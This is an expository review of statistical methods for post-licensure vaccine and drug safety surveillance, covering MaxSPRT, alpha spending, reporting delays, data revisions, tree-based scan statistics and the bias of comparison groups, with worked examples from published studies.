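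Silva and Kulldorff compared continuous and group sequential designs in 2015 and concluded that a surveillance system should obtain data as often as possible, and that analysts should test whenever new data arrive instead of waiting for more. According to the Sentinel workshop slides, for any group sequential design there is always a continuous design with a shorter expected time to signal. Frequent testing loses some power, but a somewhat longer surveillance period restores it, so the loss matters mainly when surveillance has a natural end, such as the end of an influenza season.

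Nelson and colleagues are more cautious about the first few looks. They recommend a higher early threshold or a delayed start, because several Datalink studies with flat thresholds raised false alarms on very little data. The Pentacel team waited a year and ran its first test after 33,308 doses, about 13 times the number at which a test on old Datalink records found the RotaShield problem. For a harm of that size, a year's delay would be hard to justify. Alpha fixes the total chance of a false alarm, so delaying the first look only moves false alarms to a later date. The minimum number of events that Kulldorff and Silva recommend is a better remedy, because a large risk can still cause an early signal.

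The designs that Nelson and colleagues collected show how much practice varies:

| Product monitored | Looks | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several vaccines, early Datalink studies | weekly for 2–3 years | flat |
| Pentacel | 12, after a one-year wait | flat |
| 13-valent pneumococcal vaccine | 12 | O'Brien-Fleming |
| Saxagliptin, a diabetes drug | 7 over about six years | flat |
| Rivaroxaban | 5 planned | flat |

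The choice between continuous and group sequential testing often depends on how often the database receives new data. The Datalink gets new data almost continuously, while Mini-Sentinel's data arrived about once a quarter. Among the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed in depth, ten tested weekly and five monthly. Some analysts count even monthly tests as continuous. Jeong and colleagues, for example, call their monthly Korean analysis continuous and use "group sequential" only for tests that wait for a specific amount of data.

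### Where the delay comes from

The expected time to signal in a power table covers only the time the test needs to gather enough evidence. Unfinished risk windows, late records and the gap between looks add further delay. *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink* (Leite, Thomas and Andrews, 2017) illustrates all three. The Datalink holds anonymised records from general practices covering about 6.9% of the UK population, and researchers receive a new release each month. Leite and colleagues reconstructed what each past release would have contained and ran the tests as if the data were new.

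**Unfinished risk windows.** Leite and colleagues monitored people aged 65 and over for Guillain-Barré syndrome for 42 days after influenza vaccination. Waiting for every window to close would have delayed the analysis by up to six weeks, so they counted each person's follow-up so far and reduced the expected count to match. This works well if the added risk is spread evenly over the window. If most of the harm occurs in the last two weeks, the early follow-up adds expected events but few of the extra cases, which delays the signal.

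Unfinished windows cause a different problem when people serve as their own controls. For febrile seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the risk window was days 6–21 and the control days were 1–5 and 22–32. Both periods total 16 days, so a seizure unrelated to the vaccine is about equally likely to fall in either. But a child vaccinated 21 days ago has completed 16 risk days and only five control days. If that child has had an unrelated seizure since vaccination, there is a 76% chance that it fell in the risk window. An analyst who assumed 50% would get too many false alarms, so Leite and colleagues recalculated the ratio of control time to risk time at each release.

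**Late records.** A general practitioner may take time to reach a diagnosis, or may learn of a hospital diagnosis by letter, and the practice then has to upload the record. Leite and colleagues give the example of an event on 9 October 2014 that a practice entered 32 days later, on 10 November. The next upload was 15 days after that, on 25 November, and the record appeared six days later in the 1 December release. The total delay was 53 days.

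If analysts ignore this delay, the observed count is too low relative to the expected count. For example, if only 75% of recent events are in the data, a doubled risk looks like a relative risk of 1.5. To correct for this, Leite and colleagues used past records to estimate what share of events the practices would have recorded by a given time. If that share was 75% for a patient, they counted only 75% of the patient's follow-up. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a US study of children that tested 15 outcomes monthly, made a similar correction for the time insurers take to process claims.

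The alternative is to leave out recent data until they are more complete. Datalink analysts usually wait two to three months, so an analysis on 1 March covers events up to about 1 January. Some of Mini-Sentinel's data partners waited six to nine months. The correction allows earlier testing, but it assumes that recording delays have not changed. If publicity about a possible side effect leads doctors to record cases faster, the corrected expected count will be too low and a harmless product may cause a signal.

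When data are released monthly, a test may detect a signal up to a month after the evidence becomes strong enough, with an average delay of about two weeks. More frequent releases would shorten this delay but wouldn't make doctors record diagnoses any sooner.

The test itself caused the largest part of the delay for Guillain-Barré syndrome. Only 1.89 cases were expected from the 533,110 vaccine doses given in the 2013–14 season, and 1.66 in the following season. With a minimum of four events, the MaxSPRT had 86% power in the first season to detect a fourfold risk and 33% power to detect a doubled risk. Neither season produced a signal. When Leite and colleagues added artificial cases to create a fourfold risk, the signals came at the start of January in one season and the start of February in the other. Surveillance had started in September, and they acknowledge that such signals may be too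 late, because most people receive the vaccine early in the season.

The test did better on seizures, the more common outcome. After 28,249 first doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, 11.3 seizures were expected, and the Poisson MaxSPRT found the known risk after three months (with a minimum of two events). The binomial version just missed it, and had 63% power to detect a doubled risk, compared with 73% for the Poisson version. Late records probably diluted the effect in both cases. Earlier hospital data had placed the risk in days 6–11 after vaccination, but Leite and colleagues extended the window to day 21 because a practice might register a seizure days after it happened.

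A larger database shortens only the delay caused by the test. With ten times as many patients, the influenza season would have had about 19 expected cases. Based on Kulldorff and Silva's results for T = 20, the test would then signal a fourfold risk after about 1.4 expected cases, or roughly 16 days if cases accumulated evenly. A record that takes 53 days to arrive would still take 53 days, so in a database this large, faster reporting would help more than a better test.

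### When tested data change

Records that turn out to be wrong after analysts have tested them pose a harder problem than records that arrive late. A doctor may revise an initial diagnosis, or an insurer's audit may remove it. Ivair Silva and Judith Maro address this problem in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. They call the usual assumption that tested data stay the same "anchoring".

Spending plans depend on anchoring because each new threshold builds on the earlier looks. The analyst calculates how much type I error the earlier tests used and subtracts it from the total, so the result is wrong if the earlier counts were wrong. Clinical trials rarely have this problem because they collect their own data, but surveillance relies on records that doctors and insurers keep for other purposes.

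Silva and Maro give a small example in which people serve as their own controls. The risk window covers days 1–28 after vaccination and the control window days 29–84. The control window is twice as long, so with a harmless vaccine each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window. Alpha is 5%, and the first of two looks may use half of it.

Suppose four events have occurred by the first look. The probability that all four fall in the risk window is (1/3)^4 = 0.012, which is within the allowance of 0.025. The probability that at least three do is 0.111, which exceeds the allowance, so the threshold has to be four. If there is no signal and three more events occur before the second look, the threshold becomes five of the seven events in the risk window. The total type I error over both looks is then 0.049.

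Suppose all four events appear in the risk window and the test signals, but the analysts later learn that one of them belonged in the control window. The signal was really based on three events out of four. A test with a threshold of three would have used 0.111 of type I error at the first look, more than twice the allowance for the whole of surveillance.

Recording control events as risk-window events raises the false-alarm rate, while the opposite mistake lowers power. With a historical comparator, an event can't move between the groups. Analysts can add missed events at the next look without raising the false-alarm rate, so only events that later disappear from the data raise it.

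Surveillance teams have handled revisions in several ways. Early Datalink studies froze the results of past analyses and added only new data, which preserves the spending plan but keeps known errors in the count. The Pentacel team refreshed all its data at each look and ran a second analysis with frozen data for comparison. The saxagliptin team also refreshed its data but kept earlier matches between patients where it could. Other teams have restarted their spending plans as if they had never tested, which lets them spend alpha twice. Silva and Maro find none of these solutions satisfactory.

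They propose deciding before surveillance starts how many net errors the test should tolerate. In the simplest case, the analyst adds that number to each threshold and extends the maximum length of surveillance to maintain the intended power. The test then needs no correction when errors are discovered, and it is also protected against undiscovered errors.

Silva and Maro tested this in simulations with one control per exposed person, one to ten new events per look, an alpha of 5% and a target of 90% power to detect a doubled risk. The first column below gives the net number of unexposed events wrongly recorded as exposed. A matching allowance means the analyst planned for exactly that number.

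| Wrongly classified events | Type I error, no allowance | Type I error, matching allowance | Mean events to signal at RR = 2, matching allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.041 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 64.5 |

Three false events more than tripled the false-alarm rate (type I error), and an allowance for that many false events brought it back below 5%. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated surveillance periods, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. Three false events had a similar effect in the Poisson version, where the false-alarm rate was 17.0% without an allowance and 4.7% with one. Power stayed above the 90% target in every scenario.

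An allowance for errors delays the signal, especially if the expected errors never happen. When there were no errors, the test needed an average of 52.8 events, exposed and unexposed combined, to detect a doubled risk without an allowance, and 78.1 (48% more) with an allowance of three. If the product really does double the risk, about eight of those 25 additional events are injuries it caused. An allowance should therefore be no larger than past revisions justify. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same test dataset every time the source updates and counting what has changed.

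In real data, revisions are hard to predict, and allowing for them can delay a correct signal. Silva and Maro used two extracts of the same period from nine data sites, for a product with a known side effect. The first extract had 16 events in the treatment group and four in the comparison group. The threshold was 16, so the ordinary test signalled. In the second extract, taken several months later, one comparison event had disappeared, which made the evidence of harm slightly stronger. An allowance of one would have raised the threshold to 17 and postponed the correct signal to a later look, even though the revision wasn't of the kind that causes false alarms.

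For a data source that misclassifies about 10% of events, Silva and Maro suggest an allowance of two is enough. In their simulated example of 120 events over 21 looks, nine events were misclassified, but the errors went in both directions and the net error was never more than one. The allowance had its largest effect early. After ten events the threshold was 12, so no signal was possible at that look.

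This protection depends on errors largely cancelling out. If 10% of 120 events were all wrong in the same direction, the net error would be 12, and an allowance of two would offer little protection. A new diagnostic code in medical records could cause such one-sided errors, and so could a change to the classifier that labels harmful conversations with an AI model. The analyst would then have to relabel the old events under the new definition or begin a new test with its own alpha.

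## Tree-based scan statistics

The tests described so far monitor one harm chosen in advance. A new product may also cause unexpected harms, which could appear under any of thousands of diagnoses in medical records. Testing each diagnosis separately would produce too many false alarms. For example, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety*, searched 5,866 diagnosis codes. Separate tests of these codes at the 5% level could raise as many as 290 false alarms, even if the vaccine were harmless.

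Tree-based scan statistics search all the outcomes together and keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (Kulldorff, Fang and Walsh, 2003) introduced the method and illustrated it with data on occupations and deaths from silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. Analysts now use it mostly for drugs and vaccines, with a free program called TreeScan.

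### Why the outcomes form a tree

The analyst doesn't know beforehand how broad a harm will be. *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic*, by Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues, gives the example of a drug that might damage the mitral valve, all the heart valves or the heart in general. Narrow diagnoses may each have too few cases for a signal, while a broad category can include so many unrelated cases that they hide a narrow harm. Doctors also record the same condition in different ways. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics*, a febrile seizure may appear under "convulsions", "febrile convulsions" or "complex febrile convulsions".

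A tree lets the analyst test every level of detail. Its leaves are the most specific outcomes, and its branches are groups of related outcomes, which join into larger branches. Standard medical coding systems have this structure, but other nested categories would also work, such as types of harm from an AI model. *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic* searches many medicines for one harm, severe acute liver injury, instead of the usual search for many harms from one medicine.

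The analyst has to fix the tree before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could build a category around whichever diagnoses happened to be common, and the method would not adjust for that choice.

### The algorithm

In the simplest version, each leaf has an observed count c and an expected count µ, and the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Add up c and µ for every branch.
2. Calculate the log likelihood ratio for each leaf and branch that has more events than expected. For Poisson counts, the formula is the same as in the MaxSPRT: LLR = (µ − c) + c × ln(c/µ).
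3. Keep the largest LLR in the whole tree.
4. Simulate a dataset in which the product adds no risk. To do this, draw a Poisson count with mean µ for each leaf, repeat steps 1 and 2, and again keep the largest LLR.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Rank the real maximum among the simulated ones. The p-value is the rank divided by 1,000, so a real maximum in fifth place has a p-value of 0.005.

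If the product is harmless, the real dataset comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Its maximum LLR is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. Each simulated dataset goes through the same search as the real one, so the p-value accounts for every leaf and branch searched. The analyst can get an adjusted p-value for any other branch by comparing its LLR with the same simulated maxima.

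A Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests, would also limit false alarms. But it doesn't account for the overlap between a branch and its leaves, so it sets a stricter threshold than necessary.

### A branch that signals without its leaves

In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013) applied the method to records from nine US health plans with about 3.4 million members. They compared days when members were taking a drug with days when members were not, adjusting for age, sex and health plan. The tree had 183 overlapping groups of diagnoses. The table shows one branch for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, with LLRs calculated from the published counts.

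| Diagnosis | Observed | Expected | LLR | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole branch: coronary atherosclerosis and other heart disease | 24 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Unstable angina | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Angina pectoris | 8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.66 |
| Other chronic heart disease | 6 | 3.4 | 0.8 | over 0.90 |
| Other acute ischaemic heart disease | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | over 0.90 |
| Remaining diagnoses in the branch | 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | over 0.90 |

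Each of the five groups in the branch has more cases than expected, but only their combined excess is too large to put down to chance, so the scan signals for the branch and not for any single group.

If unstable angina were the only outcome tested, the six cases against 1.5 expected would give a p-value of 0.0045. Adjusting for multiple testing with the simulations raises this to 0.26, and a Bonferroni correction for 183 groups would raise it to 0.82. For the whole branch, the unadjusted p-value of about 0.0001 becomes 0.01 with the simulations and 0.02 with Bonferroni.

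Searching the tree makes it harder to detect any particular harm. The other p-values for rosiglitazone suggest that an LLR had to reach between 5.3 and 6.0 for a signal. With 10 expected events, that means 22 or 23 observed events, while a single test of one named outcome needs only 16. If the drug doubled the risk, the single test would detect it 84% of the time, but the tree search only about 30% of the time. *Statistical Power for Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data Mining* shows how to calculate the power of a tree search before it begins. Adding more outcomes raises the LLR threshold slowly. Under a Bonferroni correction, ten times as many outcomes would raise it only from about 6 to 8.

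### Adjusting for the total number of events

The heart disease signal may be unrelated to rosiglitazone. People who need a diabetes drug have more heart disease, and more of many other illnesses, than other health-plan members. Across the whole tree, rosiglitazone users had 658 new diagnoses, compared with 428 expected.

The conditional version of the method takes the total number of events as given and looks for branches with more than their share. The analyst multiplies all the expected counts by the same factor so that they add up to the observed total, C. The statistic, which *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives in an equivalent form, is

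LLR = c × ln(c/µ) + (C − c) × ln[(C − c)/(C − µ)]

Each simulation then distributes exactly C events among the leaves at random, in proportion to their expected counts.

For rosiglitazone, the factor is 658/428, or 1.54. The expected count for the heart disease branch rises from 10.0 to 15.4, and its LLR falls from 7.0 to 2.1, which is far too low for a signal. Heart failure, with 20 cases against 3.2 expected before the correction, still has an LLR of about 13 afterwards. The drug's US label prominently warns of heart failure, so in this example the conditional version still detects an established harm while removing a doubtful signal. However, the conditional version would miss a drug that raised the risk of every outcome equally.

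### Comparing patients or periods

Studies that compare two groups of patients, or two periods for the same patients, use the Bernoulli version. For a branch with n events, c of them exposed, the unconditional formula is that of the binomial MaxSPRT, where p is again the probability that an event is exposed if the product is harmless:

LLR = c × ln[(c/n)/p] + (n − c) × ln[((n − c)/n)/(1 − p)]

The conditional formula doesn't need p. It compares the exposed share in the branch with the exposed share in the rest of the tree, which has N events in total, C of them exposed. If D(a, m) stands for a × ln(a/m) + (m − a) × ln[(m − a)/m], then

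LLR = D(c, n) + D(C − c, N − n) − D(C, N)

To simulate a harmless product, the analyst shuffles the exposed and unexposed labels among all N events.

Suppose a study matches each user of a new drug with one user of an older drug, so that p is 1/2. A branch has 12 events among users of the new drug and three among users of the older one. The unconditional LLR is 2.9. If users of the new drug had 120 of the 200 events in the whole tree, the conditional LLR for the same branch is only 1.5, because their expected share of the branch's events is then 60% rather than 50%.

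Drug studies usually compare similar patients. Wang, Maro and colleagues (2018) combined the tree scan with propensity scores in *Data mining for adverse drug events*. A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving one drug instead of another, based on recorded characteristics such as age and past illnesses. The analyst matches patients with similar scores. In a study of one outcome, the analyst can choose characteristics to suit that outcome, but a tree scan needs a single score that works for thousands of outcomes. *A General Propensity Score for Signal Identification using Tree-Based Scan Statistics* tested five candidates for such a score on four pairs of drugs with well-understood risks.

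Vaccine studies more often use a self-controlled design, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as sex or a chronic illness, but not of things that change, such as the season. Patients also tend to see doctors more often in the first two weeks after starting a drug, which can make many diagnoses look like early side effects. The conditional version corrects for this if the increase is similar across all diagnoses.

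### Searching over risk windows

All these versions require the analyst to choose a risk window, but an unexpected harm could begin the day after vaccination or a month later. The tree-temporal version therefore searches over windows as well as branches. For each branch and window, it compares the number of the branch's cases in the window with the number expected. In the conditional form, the expected number is the branch's total cases multiplied by the share of all cases in the tree that fall in that window. The analyst keeps the largest LLR across all branches and windows and does the same in every simulated dataset, so the p-value accounts for the search over both branches and windows.

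The influenza study by Jeong and colleagues covered 431,276 vaccine doses given to cancer patients aged 65 or over, with 84 days of follow-up after each dose. A window could start on any day from 1 to 28 and end on any day from 2 to 42. A minimum length excluded implausible windows, such as one that lasted only two days and began a month after vaccination. These rules allowed roughly 700 windows. Cases appeared under 1,582 codes, so there were more than a million combinations of code and window.

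After 9,999 simulations, only one branch signalled, the back disorders grouped as "other dorsopathies", with a p-value of 0.017. There were 197 cases on days 1–15, or 13 a day, and 563 on days 16–84, or eight a day. No specific diagnosis within the branch signalled, so Jeong and colleagues found it hard to connect the vaccine with any particular type of back pain, though back pain is a known side effect of influenza vaccines. When they analysed the two influenza seasons separately, neither had a signal. Testing a branch can thus reveal an excess that is too weak to find in any specific diagnosis, but the result may be too vague to explain.

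### How well the method finds real harms

*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 studies published up to May 2025. Thirteen developed the method and 31 applied it, including 16 on vaccines and ten on drugs. The Bernoulli version was the most common, used in 43% of studies, followed by the tree-temporal (30%) and Poisson (18%) versions. Thirty-three studies reported at least one statistically significant finding. This count does not show that the method is accurate, because Li and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, and they warn that journals may not have published negative results.

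Brown and colleagues compared TreeScan with the Gamma Poisson Shrinker, a method that the FDA uses on voluntary reports of side effects. The Shrinker calculates the ratio of observed to expected events for each outcome and pulls it towards the average for all outcomes, to avoid extreme estimates from small counts. Across four drugs, TreeScan produced 71 signals, and the Shrinker produced 48 of the same signals and no others. Five of TreeScan's strongest signals were not among the 48. They had many events (67 to 187) but observed-to-expected ratios of only 1.4 to 1.9, and the Shrinker signalled only when there was fairly high confidence that the ratio was at least 1.5.

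The comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding real harms, because Brown and colleagues had no list of true side effects to check against. They reviewed the signals informally and found that most were either known reactions or probably due to confounding, where users of a drug differ from other people in ways that affect their health. For example, the antifungal drug terbinafine signalled for liver disorders, a known risk, and for skin diseases, probably because doctors prescribe it to people with skin problems. The total of 71 counts some findings more than once. Cataracts and glaucoma account for almost all the cases in two broader branches, eye disorders and diseases of the nervous system and sense organs, so two findings could appear as four signals.

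Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, checked how many of 72 known reactions each method found. They pooled two phase III trials of a shingles vaccine, in which 15,455 people received the vaccine and 15,468 received a placebo, and set alpha at 10%. The self-controlled method compared different time periods among vaccinated people only. The others compared the vaccine and placebo groups, and the log-rank version also allowed for people who left the trial early. Safety experts also judged whether each signal, including those for broader branches, was a true reaction.

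| Method | Listed reactions found, dose 1 | Listed reactions found, dose 2 | Signals judged true, dose 1 | Signals judged true, dose 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-controlled tree-temporal scan | 21 of 72 | 21 of 72 | 80 of 133 (60%) | 77 of 138 (56%) |
| Vaccine against placebo | 14 of 72 | 14 of 72 | 38 of 42 (90%) | 44 of 58 (76%) |
| Vaccine against placebo, log-rank | 14 of 72 | 16 of 72 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 49 of 71 (69%) |
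| Separate tests with Bonferroni correction | 14 of 72 | 15 of 72 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 44 of 53 (83%) |

(The paper's abstract quotes the log-rank result for dose 2 beside the other methods' results for dose 1, which makes the log-rank version look worse than it was.)

The self-controlled method found the most listed reactions but also raised the most signals that experts did not confirm. For the outcomes that only this method flagged, the placebo group also reported many events soon after the injection, which the vaccine can't have caused. One likely reason for this early clustering is that some participants kept a diary of specific symptoms for only the first seven days. A placebo group would reveal this kind of bias, but a self-controlled study of routine records usually doesn't have one.

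The tree scans that used the placebo group did no better on listed reactions than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. The tree did help in the self-controlled analysis, where nine of the broader branches signalled although nothing below them did. All the methods missed most of the listed reactions, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence that a vaccine doesn't cause a particular harm. Haguinet and colleagues all work for GSK, which makes the vaccine. The experts' judgments were partly subjective.

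### Repeating the search over time

The simulations adjust for the many branches and windows in one analysis, but not for repeating the analysis as new data arrive. A team that ran a tree scan every week at the 5% significance level would average 2.6 false alarms a year for a harmless product.

One remedy is to apply alpha spending to the largest LLR in the tree. The analyst simulates many complete surveillance histories with no added risk, then sets the threshold at each look so that the share of histories that first signal at that look matches the spending plan.

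Few teams have used tree-based scans sequentially. Of the 16 vaccine studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only one did. It monitored about a million doses of one type of shingles vaccine over five looks, comparing days 1–28 after vaccination with days 29–56. The only signals were for unspecified reactions to immunisation.

The other remedy is to report a recurrence interval, which suits surveillance without a planned end. This interval is the time in which chance alone would produce, on average, one result at least as unusual as the one observed. For a weekly analysis, the interval is 1/p weeks, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 20 weeks, and an interval of one year requires a p-value of about 0.019.

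A recurrence interval describes how often false alarms occur, while alpha limits the chance of ever having one. A team that signals whenever the interval is at least a year should expect one false alarm a year for as long as it keeps monitoring. False alarms may also come in runs, because each week's analysis reuses most of the previous week's data.

### Weekly scans of pathogen genomes in New York City

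In *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*, Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025) used recurrence intervals to search for new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Their tree was the virus's family tree, in which each variant is a branch that divides into its descendants. From August 2021 to November 2023, the New York City health department ran a weekly scan of about 12 weeks of genetic sequences to find variants whose share of cases had risen during the last 14 to 28 days.

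The scan on 22 June 2023 covered 200 groups of variants, took just over four minutes, and produced the first signal for EG.5.1, a descendant of the Omicron variant. All 11 EG.5.1 cases in the 12-week period occurred between 17 May and 12 June, a window that contained about 23% of the city's sequenced cases. The expected count was therefore 2.5, and the LLR was 7.9. The recurrence interval was 35 years, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00055. Over the 27 months of surveillance, chance alone would have produced an average of 0.06 results that unusual.

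Greene and colleagues report that the signal came seven weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) designated the variant. They counted to 9 August 2023, when the WHO classified EG.5, the parent of EG.5.1, as a "variant of interest". But the WHO had already listed EG.5 as a "variant under monitoring" on 19 July, only four weeks after the New York signal. Four weeks is the fairer figure, because the signal was a reason to watch the variant and did not show that it was more dangerous.

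Even four weeks does not measure how much faster the tree scan is than another statistical method, because the WHO was making a decision about the whole world, while the scan only had to find an unusual increase in one city. Greene and colleagues also chose EG.5.1 as an example of success after they knew it had spread. Five other variants signalled in the same analysis, including one with just five cases and a longer recurrence interval, 55 years.

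The method also depends on the variant already having a name and a place in the tree. In October 2022, the scan detected a group of variants called BQ more than a month after they had arrived in the city. The software that assigns sequences to variants had been placing them in an older category, and the signal came only after the software was updated. A system that searches for unknown harms would face the same delay if none of its categories fit a new harm.

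The department also scanned *Salmonella* infections every week for a year, with a lower threshold of 100 days. At that threshold, chance alone would produce three or four false alarms a year. The scans found 17 clusters, but two were errors caused by counting the same patient twice. The other 15 were worth investigating, and seven of them remained unexplained. One cluster was a branch of seven cases that contained three smaller groups, two of which were already being investigated as multistate outbreaks.

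Twelve of the clusters were narrow enough for the laboratory's usual rules to detect, and its staff found nine of them at about the same time. They missed two because other laboratories had tested the samples, and one because of a technical fault. The three extra detections came from more complete data and a working backup, and might not have required a tree scan.

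## Comparison groups, confounding and calibration in medical data

A sequential threshold keeps false alarms at 5% only if the comparator gives the right expected count. Suppose the comparator misses a third of the cases that would have occurred without the vaccine. A harmless vaccine then has 1.5 times as many cases as expected, and the MaxSPRT will signal as often as it would for a vaccine that raises the risk by 50%. The false-alarm rate therefore equals the power Kulldorff and Silva report for a relative risk of 1.5, which at a nominal alpha of 5% is 45% at T = 20, 80% at T = 50 and 98% at T = 100.

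Statisticians call this kind of error bias, or systematic error, and more data don't reduce it. Schuemie and colleagues simulated an exposure with no effect on an outcome, plus a third factor that made both slightly more likely. As the sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around a relative risk above 1 (about 1.17, calculated from their settings). With the same bias in its comparator, a Poisson test of a harmless product would reach the critical value for T = 1,000 after roughly 330 expected events.

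### How many early signals were real

The Vaccine Safety Datalink's early record suggests that bias matters a great deal in practice. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed three years of its weekly monitoring in *Active surveillance for adverse events*. The project monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and found ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the investigators concluded that the other nine were spurious.

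Testing five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each takes 25 to 35 tests. At an alpha of 5% per test, chance alone should produce one or two false alarms, so most of the nine false alarms probably had other causes. Besides chance, Yih and colleagues list imprecise background rates, changes over time in true incidence or diagnostic coding, unsuitable comparison groups, other confounding and miscoded diagnoses. They corrected some of these problems but consider others unavoidable in any such system.

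To investigate a signal, the team checked whether the cases clustered at particular times after vaccination, reanalysed the data to adjust for confounders, and read patients' charts. These steps take time even when the signal is spurious and the public never hears of it.

### Historical comparators

A historical comparator takes the expected count from earlier records. Several years of data can give a precise rate for a rare disease, and testing can begin with the first vaccinations. But anything else that has changed since then can look like an effect of the vaccine.

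The Datalink team discovered this while testing its system on old data. Besides RotaShield, it tested the switch from whole-cell to acellular vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Studies before licensing had led the team to expect fewer fever-related seizures with the acellular vaccines, but the analysis showed more. According to Davis, recorded seizures had been rising strongly over time, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection. Children who received the acellular vaccine were vaccinated later, when the plans recorded more seizures. After the team controlled for this trend, the acellular vaccine had the lower risk, as expected.

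A modest trend can reverse a result. If a new vaccine cuts the risk of seizures by 20% while health plans begin to record 50% more seizures, the apparent relative risk is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2.

Vaccinated people may also differ from the population that supplied the historical rate. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, give the example of the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine and bruised toes, which no one believes the vaccine causes. In one database of US health records, 156,467 vaccinations were followed by 14 cases within 28 days. The expected number, based on the previous year's rate in the whole database, was 3.4, so the relative risk was 4.08. The log likelihood ratio was 9.12, far above the critical value of 1.73.

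The same vaccinated patients had 116 bruised toes outside the 28-day window. Comparing the two periods, with adjustment for age and season, gave a relative risk of 1.07 and no signal. The rates were similar, so the excess came from comparing these patients with the previous year's population.

Analysts can reduce the bias of a historical comparator by taking the background rate from people who had recently visited a doctor, or by dropping any outcome whose overall rate has changed by more than 50%. Gandhi and colleagues recommend checking each outcome for a trend and, if there is one, testing against a relative risk somewhat above 1. In some of the studies they reviewed, researchers chose the lowest or most stable historical rate to make the test more sensitive, but choosing the lowest rate also makes false alarms more likely.

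### Concurrent and self-controlled comparators

A concurrent comparator consists of other people observed over the same period, so trends in coding or disease affect both groups, but it is difficult to find people who are otherwise similar. In the 2022 comparison, Schuemie and colleagues started the follow-up of unvaccinated people either on the day of a doctor's visit or on a random day. Starting at a doctor's visit tended to make vaccines look protective, probably because people visiting a doctor are sicker. Starting on a random day tended to make vaccines look harmful, probably because the comparison group was healthier or less likely to seek care. Some bias remained even after the analysts matched or weighted people with propensity scores based on all the variables in the records, apparently because the records lacked some of the important differences between the groups.

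Self-controlled designs remove constant differences between people, even those that nobody recorded. But people tend to postpone vaccination after a serious illness, which can bias these designs by making the weeks just before vaccination look unusually healthy. Schuemie and colleagues therefore excluded the 30 days before vaccination.

Seasonal patterns can cause a similar problem. *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2023) simulated a vaccine that doubled the risk of an outcome. Vaccinations and the outcome followed the same seasonal pattern, and the historical records contained only about half as many cases as the current ones. The historical comparator greatly overestimated the risk. The self-controlled design was more accurate, but its estimate didn't reliably reach the true twofold increase even with more data.

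| Comparator | Bias it removes | Bias that can remain | Effect on delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical rate | Little, beyond the characteristics adjusted for | Trends in disease or coding; differences between vaccinated people and the earlier population | Shortest, since the comparison data already exist |
| Concurrent, unvaccinated | Trends that affect both groups | Differences in health and use of medical care | Longer, since comparison cases have to accumulate |
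| Concurrent, vaccinated earlier | The same trends, and many differences between people who do and don't accept the vaccine | Differences between early and late recipients | Short once enough people have passed the risk window |
| Self-controlled | Everything constant within a person | Season, recent illness and other changes over time | Depends on when the control period falls |

The third row describes a design that became common with COVID-19 vaccines. On each calendar day, analysts compare people still in the risk window with similar people who received the same vaccine earlier and have left the window. Gandhi and colleagues think this design improves efficiency, timeliness and control of confounding.

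For self-controlled designs, the delay depends on which days serve as the control. One version in the 2022 study used days 43 to 71 after vaccination, so each person's comparison took ten weeks to complete. Another used days 43 to 15 before vaccination, which had already passed when the risk window opened.

Most surveillance relies on historical rates for comparison. Gandhi and colleagues, who work at the vaccine manufacturer Pfizer, reviewed 18 studies in depth and found that 14 used historical rates. Eight used a concurrent comparator, and some used both types. Only two studies were self-controlled, and the review appears to count these among the concurrent ones. Sixteen studies accounted for age and 14 for sex, but only one accounted for season and only one for other illnesses. Schuemie and colleagues concluded in 2022 that adjusting for age and sex alone is probably not enough.

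Twelve of the 18 studies looked for signals without reporting a more rigorous follow-up. Gandhi and colleagues recommend using concurrent comparators where feasible, historical rates for rare events early in surveillance, and a better-controlled study at the end.

### Comparing the designs

The 2022 study tested 25 versions of these designs, along with case-control studies, on six vaccines or vaccine groups in four US databases. It used negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccines are believed not to affect, so a signal for one counts as a false alarm. An earlier test of the MaxSPRT on drugs had used only two drugs as negative controls, both antihistamines. Suling and Pigeot report that neither signalled, and that the test found the known harms of four out of five other drugs. Two controls are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate, because even if the rate were 30%, there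 would be about a 50% chance that neither signalled.

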